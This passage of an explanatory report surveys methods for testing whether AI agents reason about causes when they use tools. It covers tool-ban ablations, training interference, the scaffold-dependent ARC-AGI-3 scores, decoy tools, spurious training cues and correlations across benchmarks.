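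Thyme's results suggest that chance plays a large part. It called a tool on fewer than 3% of the problems, yet with tools available it solved about 1,460 problems that it missed under the ban. Only about 36 of those involved a tool call, so the different prompt or chance must account for the rest. Thyme's 96.0% overlap mostly compares one set of text answers with another, so it is weak evidence about the effect of tools. DeepEyesV2 is a better test because it called a tool on almost every problem.

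The averages also obscure some cases where tools helped. On TreeBench, a test of fine detail in images, DeepEyesV2 used tools to correct 19.3% of its answers but turned 10.9% from right to wrong. Thyme called a tool on only 123 mathematics problems, where it corrected about 27 errors and introduced 4. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with an agent that calls a tool mainly when it needs one.

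A language model also labelled what each tool call had contributed. With tools banned, DeepEyesV2 failed on 40.3% of the problems where the tool was labelled as having supplied new, correct information that the agent used, compared with 38.3% of all the problems with a tool call. The label therefore hardly predicted whether the agent needed the tool.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

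In two further runs, Guo and colleagues edited the agents' transcripts before the final answer. One run kept the program the agent had written but replaced its result with a blank, and the other kept the result but deleted the program. For the payment agent, the first edit would keep its request to read the log but blank out the log, and the second would keep the log but delete the request.

| Benchmark (DeepEyesV2) | Call and result | Call only | Result only | Tools forbidden |
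|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| V* Bench | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |

On most of these benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 scored only slightly lower when it never saw the result. Writing a program may help even if the program never runs, because the model has to set out the steps of the calculation. The agent may also work best in the format it was trained on. The "result only" column favours this second explanation, since on three of the four benchmarks the agent did worse when given only the result than with no tool at all. A correct result should not make an agent worse, so the unfamiliar transcript probably caused the drop, which makes the drop a poor measure of how much the call helps.

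Thyme's answers stayed slightly closer to its normal ones when it kept the tool's result, but it made so few calls that there was almost nothing to remove. On the mathematics benchmarks, it called a tool on less than 1% of problems, yet about 10% of its outcomes changed between right and wrong even in the run that kept the results, so most of those changes must be variation between runs. The same variation could explain many of DeepEyesV2's corrected and induced errors. Benchmark scores differed by at most 1.3 points across repeated evaluations, but many answers can change without moving the score much if the changes cancel out. Evaluators can measure this variation by running the unaltered agent twice and counting the answers that change.

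Both agents are small open models, and neither was trained for a test that forbids code. The ban probably lowered their scores, so their good results without tools strengthen the finding. If an agent scored far worse under such a ban, the evaluator couldn't tell whether it needed the tool or was only confused by the new instructions.

The kind of task matters more, because a picture usually contains the answer to a question about it, whereas nobody can work out by reasoning alone which port a server opened this morning. The study is good evidence that a right answer after a tool call doesn't show that the tool mattered, but it didn't measure how often tools matter in server repair.

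### Training for tools and training for reasoning

Forbidding tools during a test leaves the agent's training in place. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) varied the training instead. They used reinforcement learning to teach small open models to answer factual questions with a search engine. They counted the text of each search query as tool use and the rest of the model's writing as reasoning. The six versions were the untrained base model, one that learned only from the tool-use text, one that learned only from the reasoning text, one that learned from both, and two hybrids that used one model for the queries and another for the reasoning.

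Their method, capability effect attribution, describes each version's success on a question with the equation

log[s / (1 − s)] = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + λ₁₂x₁₂ + λ₁₃x₁₃ + λ₂₃x₂₃

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, and s is its probability. The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for the base model, tool use and reasoning. Each x is 1 if the version has that ingredient and 0 if it doesn't. A paired x, such as x₂₃, is 1 if training combined the two ingredients in one set of parameters. The λs are the effects. Six versions give six equations, enough to solve for all six λs on every question.

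The interaction between tool use and reasoning, λ₂₃, depends on only four of the versions. If L stands for log-odds,

λ₂₃ = L(both) − L(tool use) − L(reasoning) + L(base)

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Training | Success | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 0.25 |
| Tool use only | 40% | 0.67 |
| Reasoning only | 50% | 1.00 |
| Both together | 60% | 1.50 |

Tool-use training multiplies the odds of success by 2.67, and reasoning training multiplies them by 4. If the two didn't affect each other, joint training would give odds of 0.25 × 2.67 × 4 = 2.67, or 73% success. The actual success rate is 60%, or odds of 1.50, so λ₂₃ is the natural logarithm of 1.50 / 2.67, about −0.58. A negative interaction means that the two kinds of training together raise the odds less than their separate effects predict. The jointly trained model can still be the best of the four,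 as it is here.

Li and colleagues found mostly negative interactions, which they call interference, in three models and several sets of questions. The negative values were concentrated on questions that the models usually answered correctly. This may partly be a side effect of how the interactions are calculated. Each success rate was estimated from 50 answers, and the log-odds of 50 out of 50 are infinite, so the method has to cap them. If the cap is 4.6, the base model is right half the time, and all three trained versions are always right, then λ₂₃ = 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6 + 0 = −4.6. This counts as strong interference, even though joint training did no harm on that question. The high proportion of negative values therefore probably overstates the conflict.

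In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Li and colleagues froze the base model and added two small sets of trainable parameters, one for queries and one for reasoning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 39.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 33.6% for ordinary joint training. A single added set of the same total size did about as well as joint training, so adding parameters doesn't by itself explain the gain.

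The benefit may shrink in stronger models. On four benchmarks that the team used at every model size, it was 9.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter base model, 8.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, and 1.7 points for a newer 14-billion-parameter one. The study included no model near the current frontier.

The team also compared the parameter changes that each kind of text would make to a model and found them nearly at right angles. They see this as the cause of the interference, but to a first approximation, small steps at right angles neither help nor undo each other. The result is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of learning are separate than that they conflict.

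This study is only partial evidence for a special tool-use capability. It defines "tool use" as wording a search query and counts the decision to start a search as reasoning. It didn't test how models choose and sequence tools, or whether the skill carries over to the same problems in another form. It also didn't separate causal reasoning from other reasoning. Later sections cover irrelevant cues that agents pick up in training, and whether tool-use scores correlate with other abilities across many models.

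### One model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and goal by playing. Its score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different scaffolds. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

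| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 61.5 points with no reasoning effort and 35.9 points at maximum effort. Raising reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, where there was little room left to improve.

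Comparisons that ignore the scaffold can therefore be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar memory settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra was scored on different games, so the comparison is rough, but better memory alone clearly doesn't produce 99.9%.

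Better memory also gave the model no information about the games. OpenAI found that the official scaffold had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The new settings let the model keep what it had worked out itself. Astra's 99.9% is therefore still evidence that the model can discover unfamiliar rules, provided it can remember its own reasoning.

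### A scaffold that suggests the answer

Some scaffolds supply part of the reasoning. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave agents a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The agent had to find out which objects mattered, and whether one was enough or all had to be present. In the main experiment, the rule changed without warning after a set number of successes.

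The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three setups. The first had no scaffold beyond a task description. The second added a "context graph", a plan with stages for exploring, combining objects, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. The third had both the context graph and monitors that checked for signs of trouble. If a monitor detected that a reliable rule had stopped working, it added a stage to the plan with the message that the rule "appears to have changed".

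When the new rule was easy, the agent without a scaffold was right in 87.3% of 110 trials, compared with 77.3% with the graph alone and 89.1% with the graph and monitors. The lower score with the graph alone was not statistically significant, and it came from the test's design, which let an agent trigger the rule change with its last experiment and then answer before seeing any effect. This happened in 21.8% of trials with the graph alone and 10.9% without a scaffold. In trials where agents went on to see evidence of the new rule, they were right at least 97% of the time under all three arrangements.

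Accuracy differed between the arrangements when the rules were harder. In one set of trials where agents had seen evidence of the change, accuracy was 80% without a scaffold and 100% with the full scaffold. In a larger follow-up, the team attributed 94% of the gain in these trials to the graph and credited the monitors with preventing premature answers.

That 94% depends on the order in which the team added the components. They measured the graph's effect first, then the extra effect of adding the monitors. They didn't test an agent with only the monitors, because the monitors work by changing the graph. The team, from the company Amigo AI, also adopted this way of selecting trials only after earlier runs had revealed the trap.

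The monitors matter most for claims about causal reasoning because they give the agent the key hypothesis, which a programmer wrote. If an agent changes its conclusion after reading that the rule appears to have changed, its success is weaker evidence that the model can revise a causal belief unaided. The 87.3% result without a scaffold is better evidence of that, although it includes some trials where the agent answered before the rule changed. The scaffold also had monitors for rules that depend on the order of the objects and for rules that work only some of the time, but it gave no reliable benefit on either.

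### Components without a share of their own

The payment agent needs both its edit tool and its restart tool. Suppose it repairs the service in 90% of trials with both, and in none with only one. Removing either tool lowers the success rate by 90 percentage points, so the two tools together get credit for 180 points. If the evaluator instead starts with no tools and adds one, that tool appears to contribute nothing. All the success rates are already known, so further experiments can't settle which tool deserves the credit.

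Components that can replace each other produce the opposite problem. If the agent has two restart tools and either will do, removing one doesn't lower the score, so neither tool gets any credit, even though removing both would lower it by 90 points.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total by averaging over every order in which the components could be added. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies the method to agents' tools. With n tools, the share of tool i is

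φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other tools, where |S| is the number of tools in S and v is the value of the agent's result with a given set. With edit and restart, each tool adds 0 if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so each gets 45. The two interchangeable restart tools also get 45 each, because each adds 90 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. The shares always add up to the total, but a tool can get 45 whether removing it alone would lower the result by 90 or not at all.

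In AgentSHAP, v is the similarity between the agent's response with some of the tools and its response with all of them, rather than a measure of success. A tool that led the agent to a wrong answer could therefore get a high share. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-ranked tool reduced similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-ranked, so the scores do identify tools that change the response. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores don't measure how tools work together.

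Astra scored 63.4 points higher with maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with no effort in the Standard harness. The same calculation would attribute 14.7 of those points to reasoning effort and 48.7 to the scaffold. But the 14.7 averages two different effects, since raising effort added 27.5 points in one scaffold and 1.9 in the other. To predict the effect of a change, an evaluator needs those two figures.

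### The model or the system

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, a capability belongs to the model, and elaborate scaffolds obscure it. OpenAI argues that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, and recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI benefits from this recommendation because those settings raise its scores, but its customers do use the model with them.

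Each view has a weakness. Even a minimal scaffold determines what the model can remember, so no scaffold is neutral, and a model trained with access to its earlier reasoning is at a disadvantage without it. Crediting the whole system can make a model look capable because of what programmers wrote around it. The rule-based Runbook in the server-repair study described earlier contained no model.

The two views conflict less if every claim about a capability includes the conditions under which it holds. The owner of the online shop needs to know how well the whole payment agent works, and can ignore how much each part contributes. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release should consider the best scaffold a user could plausibly build. A low score in a minimal scaffold is little reassurance, as Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows.

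Anyone testing whether the model reasons about causes has to check for hints that programmers wrote into the scaffold. If the scaffold only stores the payment agent's own notes about the port, the model still did the reasoning in those notes.

A model can also build its own tools. In another ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote programs for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to model the patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Still, Astra wrote these tools while it played, so they are better evidence of what the model can work out than a developer's tools would be. An evaluator could give the finished programs to a weaker model. If that model then played as well as Astra, the difficult part was probably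 writing the programs.

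## Changing the task to separate the explanations

To find out what an agent responds to when it chooses an action, an evaluator can leave the agent intact and change one feature of the task for which the explanations predict different effects. Removing a component of the agent shows only what its success depends on. The altered task is a transfer test if it changes either the appearance or the causal structure of the original and keeps the other the same.

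### Why watching isn't enough

A DeepMind report by Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, shows why evaluators have to intervene. The team trained two simple agents to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. Agent A saw only mazes where the floor gave the answer away, with sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B saw every combination. In mazes where the floor matched the reward, both agents succeeded about 99% of the time. The team then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. For agent A,

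P(goes left | reward on left) = 0.996

P(goes left | do(reward on left)) = 0.536

The second figure is close to chance because agent A was following the floor. Agent B stayed at 0.996. Ordinary runs could not have revealed this difference, however many there were, because the floor always matched the reward in them.

Another agent passed a memory test about 98% of the time. That result alone would have suggested that it had internal memory, but it was designed without any. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which way to turn at the end, and the agent walked along the wall on the correct side. When the team pushed it to the opposite wall, it turned the correct way in about 11% of runs with one kind of tile and in fewer than 1% with the other.

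In a third case, a red agent and a blue agent stepped left or right together. One led, and the other copied it but moved at random 10% of the time. An observer can't tell from recordings which one leads, because both possibilities produce the same frequencies, but can test it by forcing the red agent to step left or right. If red leads, blue makes the same move 95% of the time, and if blue leads, only half the time. One matching move therefore favours red as leader by 1.9 to 1, and ten in a row by about 600 to 1.

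In the original payment test, the wrong port and the phrase "connection refused" always appear together, like the floor and the reward. An evaluator who separates them can learn which one the agent follows. But it is often hard to know what to separate. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the reward reveals that something is wrong, but identifying the feature the agent uses can be much harder.

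### New names, same effects

The simplest change is to rename the tools and keep their descriptions accurate. An agent that relies on familiar names should fail, while one that works from the descriptions should still succeed.

*Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) tested this with GradleFixer, an agent that repairs Android apps that fail to compile. Replacing the tools' names with generic labels such as "tool_A" lowered its first-attempt success rate only from 74.0% to 73.5%. Masking keywords in the descriptions lowered it to 63.4%, and masking both names and descriptions gave 64.9%. An agent with an ordinary command line reached 54.3%. GradleFixer clearly didn't depend on the names, and part of its advantage came from having a small set of reliable tools.

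Other agents depend on names much more. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with "func" and a number, performance fell slightly on one dataset and collapsed on two others. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), one small model, Qwen 3 4B, stayed at 100% accuracy with 15 anonymous tools, while another, the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B, fell from 100% to 80%.

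Planning problems allow a cleaner version of this test. Each problem gives a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Researchers disguise a problem by replacing every meaningful name. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, "stack" becomes "act3". A conventional planning program doesn't use the meanings of names, so its score doesn't change.

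In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and gave them to models that had no tools.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
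| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

In earlier studies, disguising the names made models fail almost completely, which persuaded many researchers that language models can't plan. Those results were correct for the models of their time but are now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes when the names were disguised.

A model can still recognise a familiar problem under its disguise. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure, including the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognise. In the published counts, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

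Since the models had no tools, a skill confined to tool calls can't explain these results. But the problems stated every effect in advance, so the results show that a model can work out the consequences of known causes, not that it can discover unknown ones.

### Familiar names, different effects

An evaluator can also keep a tool's name but change what it does, as with the payment agent's edit tool, which adds to the port number instead of replacing it. If the tool's description doesn't mention the addition, the evaluator should score what the agent does after its first call. If the description does mention it, the first call shows whether the agent used that information. *When Names Disappear* (2025) applies the same idea to code. A model has to predict what a program will do when, for example, a function that adds numbers is called "compute_max".

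In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) leave the real tools unchanged and add six kinds of decoy that look suitable but aren't, each meant to expose a particular mistake. For each kind, the table gives the share of tasks in which an agent called the decoy when it was present. The six "hosted" models are larger ones that run on their providers' servers.

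| Decoy | What is wrong with it | Hosted models (average) | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of power the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 28.4% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description omits | 9.4% | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Handles only one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Has a similar name but returns old data | 2.1% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
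| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 16.7% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 29.2% | 24.5% |

The eight models attempted 120 tasks with no decoys, with decoys chosen for each task, and with all six kinds of decoy. Each combination ran three times, with the tools in a different order each time, for 8,640 runs. With decoys chosen for each task, the average share of calls that went to a decoy ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The providers' own ranking of their models predicted these shares poorly. GPT-4.1, a mid-range model, had the highest share of any hosted model, at 31.1%.

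Strong models might have avoided the decoys by spotting stock phrases such as "returns cached data". To check, Anand and Chattaraj softened the wording and ran another 2,880 trials. The average for the three top-tier models hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. This is evidence against phrase-spotting, although the boast in a capability mirage both attracts a model to the decoy and signals that something is wrong, so softening it changes both effects.

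Some of these "mistakes" are defensible. The login decoy hides its requirement. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 needed a five-day forecast for Mumbai and called a tool built only for Mumbai forecasts, which counted as a trap. The agent's behaviour afterwards matters more. Agents that switched to a correct tool after calling a decoy completed 52% of their tasks, compared with 16% for those that didn't. An agent that tries a tool, sees an error and changes course may still understand the situation. Avoiding every decoy doesn't prove causal reasoning either, because training in tool use could teach a model to read descriptions carefully.

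### Unfamiliar tools, familiar causes

A test can also keep the causes familiar and make the tool new, as when crows moved from the trap-tube to the trap-table. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, asked people and language models to choose a replacement for a missing tool. Each of the 20 questions offered one suitable object, two that were only associated with the usual tool, and one irrelevant object. When the missing tool was a hammer, the right choice for driving in a nail was a saucepan, which is heavy, solid and flat. A screwdriver was a tempting wrong answer because people often mention it with hammers.

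The 100 human participants chose correctly about 86% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points below the human average when it had to answer immediately, but reached 85% when the prompt told it to assess each object first. Newer models have replaced both, so their scores are of historical interest. The design is still useful because always choosing an associated object would score zero. GPT-4o must have used properties of the objects, such as their weight or shape. But it only had to choose from a list, not use the saucepan and respond to what happened.

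*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that searches for such properties explicitly. Given a hockey stick that can pull an object closer, ChatGPT-5.2 suggests features that might matter, such as length or the angle of the blade. Other software changes one feature at a time, and a simulated robot tries each altered stick. The system then looks for another object, such as a selfie stick, with the features that affected success. This is causal reasoning about tools, but because programmers designed the steps, it should be attributed to the whole system rather than to ChatGPT-5.2 alone.

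The agent also needs some way to learn what a new tool does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes training small models to follow rules about tools' effects, such as whether a call changes anything. Such a rule can apply to both a calendar and a shop, but the first models received only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not the effects that the rules referred to. If the payment agent fails with a new tool whose effect it could neither read about nor try out, we can infer little about its ability to reason.

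### Finding an unknown rule

In some tests, the agent has to discover the causes itself. Many use the machine from the scaffold experiment by Alderete and colleagues, which lights up when certain objects are on it. Suppose objects A and B both matter. If the machine lights up with both on it, either one may be enough, or it may need both. The agent can find out by testing A alone, but not by testing the pair again. The evaluator picks the objects and the rule at random, so remembering an answer doesn't help.

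*Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses 45 alternating turns of guessing and testing, with four or eight objects. It also adds a rule under which the machine lights up for either of two objects but not for both. Four objects have only 15 possible combinations, and an agent gets at least 22 tests, so it could try them all without any strategy. With eight objects there are 255 combinations, so the agent has to choose informative tests.

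Alderete and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which language models reliably found "either is enough" rules but failed on "both are needed" rules. Human adults tend to make the same error, while young children don't. The error alone doesn't show that models can't reason about causes, any more than it shows that adults can't. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) compares the two more directly, giving people and six models, including GPT-5, the same kinds of rules to explore. *CausaLab* (2026) adds a transfer test in which an agent runs a limited number of experiments on one simulated crystal, then has to predict the behaviour of another that follows the same causal model.

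An agent can sometimes succeed at such a task without making the discovery. In a game by Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), called *Lomekwi*, the agent has to open a set of locked doors. Examining a door produces a random key and a shard. The right two kinds of shard combine into a machine that can produce any key, though the agent can also just keep examining doors. With ten doors, that takes 39 actions on average and the limit is 47. The team splits the success rate S into

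S = C × R × E + G

where C is the probability of collecting the right parts, R of building the machine once the agent has them, E of winning once it has built it, and G of winning without it. Larger models generally won more often, but R fell with size, and Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't show that the larger models were unable to discover it. In some versions of the game, examining doors is the better plan, so an agent may have had good reason not to experiment.

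### Removed and planted cues

The fourth change is to remove a cue the agent may rely on, or to add one where it should make no difference. *Spurious Tool Use*, mentioned in the opening section, shows how an agent can come to rely on such a cue. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant cue to every question of one type. Some cues, such as the tag "REFERENCE", suggested searching, and others, such as "CODE", suggested programming.

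After training, the team tested the agent on the other type of question, where the tool it had learned to associate with the cue was no use. They measured

ΔTool = P(calls the tool | cue present) − P(calls the tool | cue absent)

The table gives the range of this difference, in percentage points, across three cues of each kind and two sets of test questions.

| Training questions that carried the cue | Cue suggested the right tool for them | Cue suggested the other tool |
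|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (search) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematics problems (Python) | −0.3 to +5.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |

The largest effect came from a line that looked like a label from a web index. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of easy mathematics problems with this line and on 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would probably have missed the extra searches.

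The accuracy curves suggest why the agent learned such a cue only for search. Its accuracy on factual questions rose by about 30 points, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Training rewarded right answers, and searching increasingly produced them on questions with the cue, so the agent could learn to search whenever it saw the cue. It never learned to use Python well, so it had no successful use of Python to associate with a cue.

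This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that competence matters is weak. It comes from comparing one task the agent learned with one it didn't, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. The team also tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per condition. A better test would measure the cue's effect at intervals as the agent improves, or train the agent until it also masters Python. The evidence that the cue's meaning matters is stronger, because the team changed only the cue and kept the same factual questions.

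The habit also depended on a strong link between the cue and factual questions in the training data. With one cue, the effect on harder mathematics problems was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, 11.7 when the link was 80%, and zero when it was 70%. In a separate experiment, penalising tool calls that another model judged unnecessary nearly eliminated the habit without reducing accuracy.

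### Five principles from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply five principles from research on animals to transitive inference, which means concluding that "A is bigger than C" from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". They tested GPT-4o, so the scores are also out of date, but the example shows how the principles work in practice.

One principle is to design the controls an opponent would use to try to prove you wrong. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees matched pictures with over 90% accuracy, but further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate responses. For GPT-4o, the team replaced the words "bigger than" with the symbol ">", which should not affect a model that is making the inference.

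Another way to change the task is to vary the materials. GPT-4o scored 100% on simple questions about letters, 97% on animals listed by size and 92% on random strings. It scored 78% when the prompt listed the animals in reverse order, which conflicted with its knowledge of animals. The number of examples can matter too. Pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those trained with up to 768 learned a general rule.

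The team also recommends studying failures in detail. GPT-4o made more errors on items close together in the list than on items far apart, as people, pigeons and monkeys do. That resemblance doesn't show that it reached its answers the same way, so the team also advises keeping claims about behaviour separate from claims about mechanism. Biologists, for example, call it "functional teaching" when adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, because the behaviour works as teaching whether or not the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.

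The last principle is to give the subject a task it can fully engage with. The final experiment in *Position* used a format common in animal research. GPT-4o chose between pairs of unrelated words and learned only whether each choice was correct. It mastered each pair within three to five trials but scored 40% on new combinations, where guessing would give 50%.

GPT-4o's failure on the final task doesn't establish Rane and colleagues' conclusion that it had no general ability to make transitive inferences, because the task didn't specify that the words had an order. Without an order, C may beat A even if A beats B and B beats C, as in rock-paper-scissors. The change removed this information as well as the familiar wording, and either loss could explain the failure.

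### When the change makes the task harder

The main objection to altered tasks is that a change meant to expose a missing capability may also add a new difficulty, and the agent may fail because of that difficulty instead.

Even changes that look harmless can cause this problem. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues disguised the objects in their game with made-up words, random strings, or single letters. Claude Opus won most often with single letters, in 26 of 40 games, and it avoided both inventing things and losing track of them only with letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on disguised planning problems and sometimes reached its length limit. In early runs of the decoy study, the tools returned obvious placeholders. The stronger models noticed and stopped working, which lowered their success rates and made them look better at avoiding decoys.

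Evaluators can measure the added difficulty with a matched control, a change of similar size that leaves the critical feature intact. Suppose the payment agent repairs 90% of faults normally and 60% when the evaluator deletes "connection refused" from the log. If deleting an equally long but irrelevant line lowers the rate to 85%, about 25 of the 30 lost points are specific to the phrase. But the phrase also carries information about the fault, so the evaluator should check that the rest of the log is enough to find the fault.

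A human baseline helps with that check. In a second experiment, Gjerde and colleagues added five more objects to each question about missing tools, and people did significantly worse, as the models did. A drop in a model's score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Replacing the words with pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since Claude did well above chance with words, this suggests it had a problem with images. People have their own weaknesses, though, and a disguise that confuses them may not confuse a model.

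Practice trials can remove difficulties that come only from an unfamiliar format. Before the payment test, an evaluator could let the agent try the altered edit tool on a spare service. If the agent sees that entering 5 raises the port by 5 but still enters 8080 on the real service, unfamiliarity is a weak explanation for the error. The practice should use different numbers from the test, or the agent could succeed by repeating what worked.

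Finally, evaluators can change the task in steps. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a series of tests that alter a tool's name, its description, or the names of its inputs, then all three together, while keeping the descriptions accurate. A separate test adds misleading tools. If performance collapses as soon as the name changes, the agent probably relied on the name. A gradual decline is harder to interpret, because the task may be getting harder or the agent's knowledge may only partly carry over. Déletang and colleagues found such a decline in an agent that had learned to collect rewards only in the southern part of a room. It succeeded 99% of the time there, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. A second agent, trained on the whole room, succeeded about 99% of the time everywhere, so the north was no harder in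 itself and the first agent's decline came from what it had learned.

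## Comparing scores across many models

Experiments on a single agent are slow, but developers and testers have already published thousands of scores for many models. If one general ability drives success with tools, the models that do best on tool-use tests should also do best on tests without tools. If success depends on a special capability, some models should do consistently better or worse with tools than their other scores predict.

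### Correlation and components

Suppose five models take two ordinary tests and two tool-use tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Quiz | Mathematics | Server repair | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 25 | 25 | 37 |
| B | 66 | 42 | 28 | 22 |
| C | 62 | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| D | 74 | 74 | 36 | 54 |
| E | 77 | 59 | 71 | 71 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together:

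r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

x and y are a model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across models. An r of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. For the quiz and mathematics, r is 1,166 / 1,346, or 0.87. It is also 0.87 for the two tool-use tests, but only 0.49 to 0.62 for pairs that mix a tool-use test with an ordinary one. Models that score well on one test therefore tend to score well on the others, and the tool-use tests also have something in common that the ordinary tests don't share.

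Principal component analysis separates these patterns. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures most of the variation between models, then an uncorrelated sum that captures most of what remains, and so on. In this table, the first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 74% of the variation. The second measures the difference between scores on the tool-use tests and the ordinary ones, and accounts for 19%. On server repair, their general levels predict scores of 50 for model D and 60 for model E, but D scores 36 and E scores 71. Factor analysis is closely related, but first separates out the variation specific to each test.

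Random numbers also produce components, especially with so few models. Researchers therefore compare their components with those from random data of the same size, a check called parallel analysis.

### One large component and a small one

Real benchmark scores have a large general component. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, with fairly similar positive weights on science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. A separate Epoch AI comparison used rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

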